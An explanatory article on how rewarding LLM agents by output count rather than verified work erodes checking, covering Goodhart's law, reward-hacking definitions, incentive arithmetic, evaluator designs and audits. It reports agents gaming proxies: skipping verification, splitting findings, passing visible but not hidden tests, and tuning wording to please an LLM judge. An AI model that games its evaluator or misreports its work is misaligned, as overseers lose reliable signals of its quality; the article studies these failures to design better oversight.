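# How rewarding output counts instead of verified work changes the behaviour of LLM agents over time

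## Counted outputs, verified outputs and what it means for standards to erode

Suppose a company gives an AI agent several years of sales records and asks it for research findings. Every day the agent analyses the data and files several short findings, for example that customers who receive a late delivery are half as likely to order again. A separate program, the evaluator, scores each day's work. The company can design it to give one point for every finding, or to re-run each analysis on records the agent has never seen and give points only for findings that those records also support. The agent, data and instructions are the same under both designs, and the first day's findings may look much the same too. It is less clear whether weeks of scoring by count would lead the agent to accept weaker evidence before filing a finding, and whether that change would persist after the scoring stopped.

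A counting evaluator rewards the number of outputs without checking them. A verifying evaluator bases the reward on a check of the outputs against something the agent does not control, in this case the unseen records. The company wants true and useful knowledge about its customers, so the number of findings is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the evaluator rewards in place of what the company wants. The number of findings that pass the check is also a proxy, since a finding can be true and trivial, but it is a much closer one.

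On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics preprints that one of its internal models had written. Mathematicians will need far longer to establish how many are correct, new and interesting than anyone needed to count them. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a formalization in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In an earlier and much smaller release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all ten results had a Lean certificate. None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI rewarded its model per manuscript.

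### How a score reaches an agent

An LLM agent is built around a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters called weights. The model only takes in text and produces more text, so developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model instructions and a record of the work so far, and the model writes the next step, often a call to a tool such as a database query. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record and returns everything to the model. This repeats until the job is finished. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, long-running agents usually also have a memory, which may be just a file of notes that the program reloads when work resumes.

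A reward, or score, is a number the evaluator gives to an output or a whole day's work. It has an effect only when someone or something uses it, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Developers can update the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They can leave the weights unchanged, draw several outputs and keep the one with the best score. Or the score can shape text that the model will read later, such as its instructions, examples or memory.

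A weight update alters the model, so its effects can carry over into unrelated tasks even when the memory is empty, and it is hard to tell what has changed. With fixed weights, only the persistent text differs from one day to the next. Wahi writes the probability of an output y on a task x as q₀(y | p, x), where q₀ is the unchanging model and p is the persistent text. Restoring the original p therefore restores the original behaviour.

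However, an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Wahi describes a production system in which revising the prompt raised an LLM judge's acceptance rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is one example, not a controlled experiment, but it shows that a score can change an agent's behaviour through text alone. By day 30, the sales agent's notes may contain 29 daily scores and any working habits that went with them.

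### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the problem with proxies well before AI researchers did. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, worked on a study suggesting that the demand for money in the UK had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for giving up direct controls on lending. Bank lending and the broad money supply then grew very fast in 1972 and 1973, and the relationship broke down. Goodhart attributed this partly to banks competing so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, which increased the measured money supply but had little other effect.

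Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar relationships broke down in most developed countries at the time, and that the central bank's chosen indicator almost always failed worst. He made this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that a pattern seen in past statistics tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) used it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, taking it almost word for word from Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*.

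Neither wording explains why a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | An example with counted findings |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The company keeps the agent with the highest monthly count, which partly had lucky data |
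| Extremal | The proxy reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | Up to ten findings a day, more findings meant more work; at 300 a day the agent is reporting every cell of one table |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a path that does not lead to the goal | Rich data used to produce long lists of findings; an order to file twenty a day lengthens the list but does not enrich the data |
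| Adversarial | An agent with different goals works on the proxy | An agent that earns a point per finding splits one result into five |

In the regressional variant, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. A very high M usually means a high G together with a lucky draw of noise, so G will be predictably lower than M. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. How much harm it does depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak when the noise follows a normal distribution, since a higher M still brings a higher G, though by less than one would hope. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. Counted findings are probably closer to the thick-tailed case, because a dataset holds a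 limited number of true findings worth reporting, while there is almost no limit on how many an agent can file.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical causal example from language model training, in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model, which developers train to score outputs, may then learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores yields longer answers of no higher quality.

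Rewarding agents for each finding mostly produces the adversarial variant, in the form Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, where the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the formal version, the agent's goal after the incentive equals its earlier goal plus the evaluator's metric. The agent keeps its earlier goal, which will matter for the question of what it has lost when it stops checking.

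Maximizing a proxy does not always do harm, because the result depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research success rises at first, then falls as the staff stop caring about originality and flood journals with variations of the same paper. Whether the department ends up worse off depends on where it began. Neth illustrates this with two valuable features, x and y, whose sum is the true value. A budget keeps 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and the proxy measures only x, so maximizing it brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they both start at 2. By the same reasoning, a counting evaluator might do some good with an agent that had hardly produced anything before. A proxy is hackable, roughly, if an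 agent can raise it while lowering the true reward, which depends on both the proxy and the agent's options.

### What an evidence standard is

A count of findings leaves out, above all, checking. An agent's evidence standard is the amount and kind of support it requires before it asserts or submits a claim. Two agents require different amounts of support if one submits a correlation the first time it finds it and the other waits until it finds it again in a different year's records. Re-reading notes and running a test on fresh data are both "checking" in some sense, but they provide different kinds of support.

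The kind of evidence matters because agents often choose their own evidence. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) reports, from a study with simulated data, that an agent could change a fixed verifier's conclusion by selecting which view of the data to present. Such an agent has evidence for its claim but is still applying a low standard.

An agent's accuracy can be a poor guide to its evidence standard, because the agent may have remembered the answer or guessed well. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined this by altering the data in a benchmark to support a different answer from the one in the answer key. Runs that followed the altered data scored below runs that ignored them nearly nine times in ten. To learn about an agent's evidence standard, a researcher therefore has to look at what the agent did before it made the claim, including which tests it ran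 and how it reacted when one failed.

### Immediate response, drift and carry-over

Suppose a researcher records the share of findings that the sales agent re-tests on fresh data before filing them. The agent works for five days without a score, twenty days under a counting evaluator, and five more days without a score. The share is 80% at the start and 50% on day 25. Saying that the agent's standards have eroded could mean three different things.

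An immediate response is the difference in behaviour that appears as soon as the agent knows what the evaluator scores. Drift is a change in behaviour that grows with exposure while the task and the scoring rule stay the same. Carry-over is the part of a change that remains after someone removes or replaces the scoring rule. The invented figures below show the percentage of findings that four imaginary agents re-test.

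| Agent | Day 5 (no score) | Day 6 (counting starts) | Day 15 | Day 25 (counting ends) | Day 26 (no score) | Day 30 (no score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response only | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Drift only | 80 | 80 | 66 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Drift with carry-over | 80 | 80 | 66 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| A mixture | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

Measurements from days 5 and 25 alone would not distinguish the four agents. The agent with only an immediate response has not changed through experience. It read the scoring rule, cut its re-testing overnight and resumed it when the rule was removed, and a fresh copy would do the same on its first day. In the drifting agents, change accumulated between day 6 and day 25. The mixed agent lost 15 points at once and another 15 through drift, and 10 of those 30 points remained as carry-over. Carry-over can also occur without drift. An agent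 could drop to 50% on day 6, stay there, and fail to recover fully when the counting stops.

Real data would be noisier, and other causes can produce each pattern. If the easy findings run out by day 15, the task has changed, so a later decline may not be drift. To test for carry-over, a researcher has to remove the score, make sure the agent knows it is gone, and give the agent the same work. An agent that doesn't know may still be following old notes about earning a point per finding.

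Researchers who study "goal drift" use the term more broadly. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. Deviation while a competing goal is present could be an immediate response, but deviation that persists after the agent has finished with the other goal is close to carry-over. They also found that agents became more prone to repeating patterns as their context grew, which could plausibly cause drift in the narrower sense.

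*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent agents in a simulation of stock trading. They held to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An agent can therefore seem to have been changed by long exposure when it has had none. Both studies concern goals rather than evidence standards, so they show at most that this type of change can happen.

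### Checking less without believing less is enough

An agent that files untested findings has, by definition, lowered its standard for filing under that score, but this doesn't mean it now treats untested findings as established. A translator paid by the page may stop proofreading and still know that the pages contain mistakes. The sales agent has a similar incentive, because each re-test uses steps that could have gone into another rewarded finding. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the metric has been added to the agent's earlier goal without replacing it, so the earlier goal should govern behaviour again once the metric is removed.

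To tell these cases apart, the researcher can ask the agent, outside the scored task, how likely one of its untested findings is to hold up on fresh data. If the agent answers 40%, and goes back to re-testing as soon as correct findings are rewarded, it probably still judges evidence as it did before and had only reduced its effort. If it answers 95%, where earlier it would have given 40% for a similar finding, and describes untested results as established in work that nobody scores, there is much stronger evidence that its standard has changed.

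Even then, "belief" is shorthand for a pattern in what the model asserts and does, and a model's stated confidence may not reliably predict how it will act. Carry-over can also have a simpler explanation. An agent that has filed several hundred reports without a re-test may just be copying their format. If so, deleting the old reports from its memory could be enough to make it start re-testing again.

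## Why paying by the count makes checking unprofitable

An evaluator that counts claims doesn't penalize an agent for checking its work, but the agent could use that time to produce more rewarded claims. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much it improves the claims. Let d be the time the agent needs to draft a claim and c the time it needs to check one. An unchecked claim is true with probability p₀ and a checked claim with probability p₁.

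Suppose the sales agent has 60 minutes a day and takes 2 minutes to draft a claim and 4 more to check it. Its unchecked claims are true 60% of the time. Its checked claims are true 95% of the time, because the agent fixes the errors it catches but misses a few. If it checks nothing, it files 30 claims, of which on average 18 are true and 12 are false. If it checks everything, it files 10 claims, of which on average 9.5 are true and 0.5 are false. The minutes could also stand for the number of steps or the amount of text that the developers allow the agent.

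| Scoring rule | Points if the agent checks nothing | Points if the agent checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per claim | 30 | 10 |
| 1 point per true claim | 18 | 9.5 |
| 1 point per true claim, minus 0.5 per false claim | 12 | 9.25 |
| 1 point per true claim, minus 0.74 per false claim | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 point per true claim, minus 1 per false claim | 6 | 9 |

When it is paid by the count, the agent earns three times as much if it doesn't check its claims. It still earns more without checking when the evaluator can recognize true claims and pays only for those. In the four minutes that one check takes, the agent can draft two more claims, of which 1.2 will be true on average. The check can add at most 0.95 of a true claim, so the agent would earn more by moving on even if it knew the draft was false. It also has no reason to withhold the false draft, since there is no penalty for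 filing it.

### The general condition

Let L be the number of points the evaluator deducts for a false claim when a true one earns 1 point. Checking pays if it brings in more points per minute:

(p₁ − (1 − p₁)L) / (d + c) > (p₀ − (1 − p₀)L) / d

Solving for L gives:

L > (p₀(d + c) − p₁d) / ((1 − p₀)(d + c) − (1 − p₁)d)

With the numbers above, the deduction L has to exceed 1.7/2.3, or about 0.74, for checking to be worthwhile. If the evaluator deducts nothing, the condition becomes p₁/p₀ > 1 + c/d, which means checking has to multiply the chance that a claim is true by more than it multiplies the time per claim. In the example, it multiplies the chance by about 1.6 and the time by 3. Without a deduction, the agent would check only if a check took less than about 70 seconds, or if fewer than about 32% of its unchecked claims were true.

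Faster drafting makes checking less attractive. If the agent learns to draft a claim in one minute and a check still takes four, each check takes the time of four new drafts instead of two, and the deduction has to exceed 1.05 instead of 0.74 to make checking worthwhile. This matters particularly for AI because language models have made drafting very fast.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never runs out of claims to draft. If the data supports only ten claims, or the evaluator accepts only ten a day, the agent drafts them in 20 minutes and has exactly enough time left to check them all. Under a reward for the number of claims, it then earns 10 points whether or not it checks. Under a reward for true claims, it earns 9.5 points if it checks and 6 if it doesn't.

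If the agent drops failed claims instead of repairing them, it ends the hour with only about six true claims and hardly any false ones, so the deduction has to exceed about 1.03 before checking earns more than not checking. This calculation assumes that the evaluator catches every false claim. An evaluator that inspects only some claims would need a larger deduction.

The agent in the example cares only about points. An agent that keeps its earlier goal alongside the evaluator's metric may also mind filing false claims. Under a plain count, it would still check everything if it minded each false claim as much as losing about 1.74 points. Two agents can therefore face the same incentive and behave differently. The incentive can also have an effect even if no agent works it out, because developers who keep the highest-scoring agents may end up selecting careless ones.

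### Earlier versions of the argument

Management researchers and economists made much the same argument about people. Kerr wrote in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 article, that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The company with the counting evaluator rewards the number of findings while hoping for reliable ones. Kerr's remark about pretending also suggests a problem with the obvious remedy of paying extra for findings that the agent has marked as checked, since the agent can mark them without checking.

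Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. A company that needs many ideas might reward the number of findings and rely on its analysts' professional pride to keep them accurate. This only works if something other than the reward sustains accuracy.

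*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a higher reward for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. For the sales agent, filing is the measured task and checking is the unmeasured one. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage would be to give the agent its instructions but no score, which helps only if the agent is already inclined to check.

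### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise definition of a proxy that can mislead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "check every claim", and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions, with averages J₁ and J₂, are hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

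J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

Suppose a false claim costs the company as much as a true one earns. When the agent stops checking, the count rises from 10 to 30 but the company's benefit falls from 9 to 6, so the count is hackable. If a false claim costs only half as much, the benefit rises from 9.25 to 12, and the count is unhackable as long as the agent has only these two policies. Even at this lower cost, the count becomes hackable if the agent can also guess, writing a claim a minute of which 20% are true. It then files 12 true claims and 48 false ones, which gives the highest count of the three policies and a benefit of −12.

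Skalse and colleagues show how easily this happens with the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply decides for each room whether to clean it.

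Even this better proxy fails once the robot can choose at random. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time, it scores only 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every random mixture of actions is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. But with a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that leaves out some of the true reward's distinctions.

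LLM agents normally choose their words partly at random and can write a claim in countless ways, so almost any count is hackable in this sense. The definition is therefore a weak guide to what will happen. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, since an agent may never find the harmful policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Optimizing for the proxy counts as hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the sales agent used to check every claim, rewarding it by the count lowers the company's benefit from 9 to 6, which is hacking. If it used to file only five checked claims a day and then stop, the benefit rises from 4.5 to 6, which isn't hacking, even though the agent now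 files 12 false claims a day.

### Developers with an output target

If the model is right, we should expect people with an output target to check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set such a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the shared code.

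The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

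The model predicts this decline in checking, but the sales agent spends its own time on checks, whereas the developers passed most of the review work to colleagues. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment.

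Padding was less evident. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting work to inflate the count would have made pull requests smaller. He and colleagues estimate that a given developer's output of new features grew 2.1-fold and of bug fixes 2.6-fold, both faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers treat these checks as evidence against metric gaming, but not as evidence that the added code was valuable.

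Quality did not visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Reversals are better evidence because they come after the merge, but the growing number of pull requests dilutes their share, and many defects never lead to a reversal. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out slower damage to the code.

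It is also unclear how much the target contributed to any of this. Output changed by only about 10% around the announcement. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI tools and kept growing as they used them more. By the condition derived above, easier drafting makes checking less worthwhile even when the rewards stay the same. The company had both an output target and much easier drafting, and every developer faced the target from the same date, so the study cannot separate the target's effect from that of other company-wide changes.

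Evidence from other organizations is inconclusive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations, including prominent AI developers and larger organizations with notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. These organizations are also hard to compare with the company that had the target, because only 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period, against about 90% at that company.

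A count can also stop reflecting the final product when nobody has set a target for the count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimate that successive AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, while the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase.

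Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. They cannot tell whether the new apps attracted few users because the apps were poor or because people need time to find them, so the study isn't evidence that developers lowered their standards. It does show that commits would be a misleading proxy, because they almost tripled while releases grew by less than a third.

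### From developers to agents

All three studies concern people who use AI, rather than AI agents that are themselves scored. At the company with the target, a model could have learned of it only if developers mentioned it in their instructions or files. The target also applied to the whole organization, and the paper does not describe a payment for each pull request. The studies therefore did not directly test whether an agent would lower its standard of evidence.

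The worked example leaves out other reasons the developers had to care about errors. A developer who merges faulty code may have to repair it later and may lose the respect of colleagues. These consequences act like the deduction L, even if the official metric has none. An agent that stops existing when its task ends doesn't face them. It may have learned in training to avoid false claims, which could have a similar effect, but the strength of that effect has to be measured in experiments on agents.

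The tradeoff between drafting and checking carries over best to agents, because limited time forces it on whoever does the work. An agent with a fixed number of steps has to draft less to check more, just as a developer does. The company's experience also suggests looking for the effect in review. Pull requests grew and reversals did not become more common, but careful review fell by almost half. Someone who tracked only the number of outputs and their obvious failures would have missed the change.

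The decline in review lasted for months, but it doesn't show drift, because the reviewers' workload doubled and the AI tools improved over the same period. Reviewers who approved more code without comment may still have thought it deserved a closer look.

### When a count does no harm

The company can sometimes gain from less checking. The threshold of 0.74 applies to it as well as to the agent, so if a false claim costs the company less than 0.74 of what a true one brings in, it is better off with the 30 unchecked claims. This could happen when the company wants ideas to test and can discard bad ones at a glance. If each false claim costs it only 0.1, the unchecked claims are worth 16.8 to it and the checked ones 9.45. But if its staff need four minutes to check each claim, they will spend two hours checking the 30 claims that the agent didn't check.

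Neth gives a general condition under which maximizing a proxy must eventually make things worse than they were. The proxy must leave out some feature that is currently above its lowest possible level, and every outcome in which that feature falls to its lowest level must be worse than the present one. For the sales agent, that feature is checking. If the agent now checks everything and a false claim costs the company as much as a true one brings in, the condition holds for the two policies in the table, because the company's benefit falls from 9 to 6 when checking stops. The condition doesn't hold if a false claim costs half as much.

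A count is also fairly safe when the agent can't produce more claims by taking less care. If a company asks for one verdict on each of 200 customer complaints, the number of verdicts shows whether the agent has finished, and inventing extra complaints wouldn't help it. The agent could still rush if finishing early brought it more work to score, so the count is harmless only if the agent can't use the time it saves by skipping checks to earn more reward.

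## How an evaluator can reward verified work, and where that fails

An evaluator that rewards verified work has to find errors and deduct points for them, at a cost the company will accept. In the 60-minute example, checking began to raise the sales agent's score only once each false claim lost it about 0.74 points, so rewarding true claims without penalizing false ones was not enough to make checking worthwhile.

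### Executable checks

In the simplest design, a program tests the agent's output, and the evaluator rewards the agent if the output passes. For code, the test is usually a set of inputs with known correct results. For a mathematical proof, it can be a check in Lean, and for a sales analysis, a re-run on unseen records. The wording of the agent's report doesn't affect the result, so the agent gains nothing by writing persuasively.

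However, an automated check tests only what someone has written into it. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from formal statements, but a person still has to judge whether those statements express the intended theorem. A finding about a company's late deliveries can hold up on new records and still be useless to the company. Agents that can see the tests may also write code that passes them without solving the general problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a benchmark, SpecBench, that measures this as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The gap grows steeply as tasks get longer.

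An agent can also score well by filing many baseless findings. Suppose 5% of them pass the re-run on unseen records by luck. An agent that files 300 in a day would then earn about 15 points, against 9.5 for a day of careful work. Deducting one point for each failed finding would lower its score to -270. The deduction protects less if the evaluator uses the same records every day and tells the agent which findings passed, because the agent gradually learns what the records contain. The company could instead test each finding on the following month's orders, but the agent would then wait weeks for its score.

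### A language model as judge

No program can test an explanation of why sales fell in March. Developers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade such work, and the evaluator turns the grade into a reward. Many judges receive only the user's request and the agent's answer. They can detect that an answer is confused or incomplete, but not that it contradicts a document they weren't given.

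*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a set of answers whose errors people had marked. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot.

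Using a better judge did not make up for the missing passages. On the same collection, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-priced judge with the source scored 0.336. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and most of its complaints are right. But the judge may not need the whole source. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source.

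A poorly informed judge can also make the work worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers in response to a judge's complaints, then used a program to measure what share of the user's requirements the answers met. That share fell from 84% to 70% when the judge had seen only the answers. It rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any complaints. The judge's complaints led the model to break 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 when it revised without them.

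That judge had less information than most judges in use, since it was not shown the request. In a more realistic test, the judge had the question and lacked only the source material. The share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but it also fell to 74% when the model revised without any complaints, so the judge may not have caused the loss. Kumar and colleagues also report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance. Their experiments tested feedback rather than rewards, but a reward based on the same verdicts would contain the same errors.

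A judge that reads only the sales agent's daily report would reward well-written reports. The agent may also learn the judge's preferred wording, as happened in Wahi's production system. The company should therefore show the judge the records behind each finding and the queries the agent ran.

A judge with access to such evidence still has to check claims against it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that looks for evidence in the final state of the agent's environment, such as its saved files, and in the trace, which records the agent's actions and what each tool returned. The system has to name a source for every claim it relies on, and a separate step checks the claim against that source. In one example, a saved report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the trace showed that the figure in the account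 data was $1,832.48.

Sanayei and colleagues compared five verifiers with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Their system reached an F1 score of 0.96. Two verifiers that could read the state but not the trace scored 0.92, and one that read only the agent's response scored 0.65. But another verifier that could read both the state and the trace scored only 0.52. Their system cost about 12 cents per criterion, compared with 3 cents for the response-only verifier. Scale AI tested its own product on its own collection of tasks, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere.

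### Random audits with a fine

If a thorough check takes a lot of resources, the evaluator can check only some of the claims and penalize the errors it finds more heavily. Suppose the sales agent earns 1 point each time it files a claim. The evaluator then audits a random share of the claims, at an audit rate a. If an audited claim is false, the agent loses that point and a further F points as a fine.

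Each false claim therefore costs the agent a(1 + F) points on average. Since 12 of the 30 unchecked claims are false, against 0.5 of the 10 checked ones, checking pays if

10 − 0.5a(1 + F) > 30 − 12a(1 + F),

which simplifies to a(1 + F) > 20/11.5, or about 1.74. With the notation of the general condition, the threshold is c / ((1 − p₀)(d + c) − (1 − p₁)d). A low audit rate can thus provide the same incentive as a full check, as long as the fine rises to compensate.

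An auditor who misses errors weakens the incentive just as a lower audit rate does. If the auditor recognizes a false claim with probability s, the condition becomes a × s × (1 + F) > 1.74.

| Audit rate | Smallest fine if the auditor catches every error | Smallest fine if the auditor catches 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 23.8 |
| 1% | 173 | 247 |

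These figures are averages, and daily scores depend heavily on luck when audits are rare. At a 10% audit rate, an agent that checks nothing goes uncaught on about 29% of days and collects all 30 points on those days. An agent that reacts to its daily score will therefore sometimes be highly rewarded for careless work.

Luck matters even more if the score can't fall below zero. Suppose a single caught error reduces the day's score to zero. At a 10% audit rate, the agent then averages 8.8 points a day without checking its work and 9.5 with checking. At a 5% audit rate, it averages 16.4 without checking and 9.8 with checking, so no fine, however large, would make checking worthwhile.

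Large fines also cause harm when the auditor rejects true claims. With a 10% audit rate, a fine of 100 and an auditor who wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, an agent that checked everything would lose 4.6 points a day on average, so it would do better to file nothing.

Several imperfect auditors can together catch as many errors as one better auditor. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an agent that reports its own success. If unverified claims of success earn any bonus, the agent claims success every time. When several independent auditors check a claim, the chance that they all miss a false one is the product of their miss rates. Two auditors who each catch 70% of errors would together miss 9%, which lowers the smallest fine needed at a 10% audit rate from 23.8 to 18.1. The auditors must be independent for this to hold, and two copies of the same judge reading the same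 report will probably miss many of the same errors.

Su presents this product as an upper limit on the share of claimed successes that are false. It is safer to read it as the chance that any one false claim passes, because if an agent makes only false claims, every claim that passes is false.

In Su's simulations, a system that combined checks with other incentives reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulated agents responded to incentives because Su programmed them to. In Su's experiment with two real models and 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on verified success. Assigning computing resources according to the task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This experiment measured whether the models could do the tasks, so it doesn't show that audits lead real agents to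 make fewer false claims.

### When the auditor also earns rewards

So far the company has set the audit rate. If the auditor is another AI agent that earns its own rewards, the rate depends on whether auditing is worthwhile for that agent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver and an auditor. The solver gains Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if an audit exposes it. Wrong answers are unprofitable if the audit rate times D is greater than Ω.

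The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer, pays a cost for every audit and pays a further cost if the answer turns out to be sound. As the solver improves, the auditor finds fewer errors, and beyond some point an audit costs more than it brings in. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when

share of sound answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

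audit rate = Ω / D.

Suppose the auditor earns 5 points for each catch and loses 1 point for each audit and another for each false alarm. The share of sound answers is then 4/6, or about 67%. If Ω is 1 and the penalty D is 2, the auditor examines half the answers. Raising D to 10 reduces the audit rate to 10%, but the share of sound answers stays at 67%. To reduce errors in this model, the company has to change the auditor's rewards, for example by awarding more points for each catch.

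Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents in training will not in general settle at this balance. They propose adjusting both agents' rewards during training so that the solver stays honest and the auditor keeps checking. They first tried this in a toy game between two very small neural networks, where several methods of choosing rewards improved the outcome. The company can avoid the problem more simply by setting a fixed audit rate itself, provided the auditor examines each selected claim properly.

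### Penalties for error and the option to abstain

A company may prefer no answer to a wrong one. The evaluator can then score a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −L and an abstention as 0. An agent that thinks its answer is correct with probability q expects q − (1 − q)L points from giving it. This is positive only if

q > L / (1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the company sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives a penalty of L = t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. If the penalty is zero, the agent should always guess.

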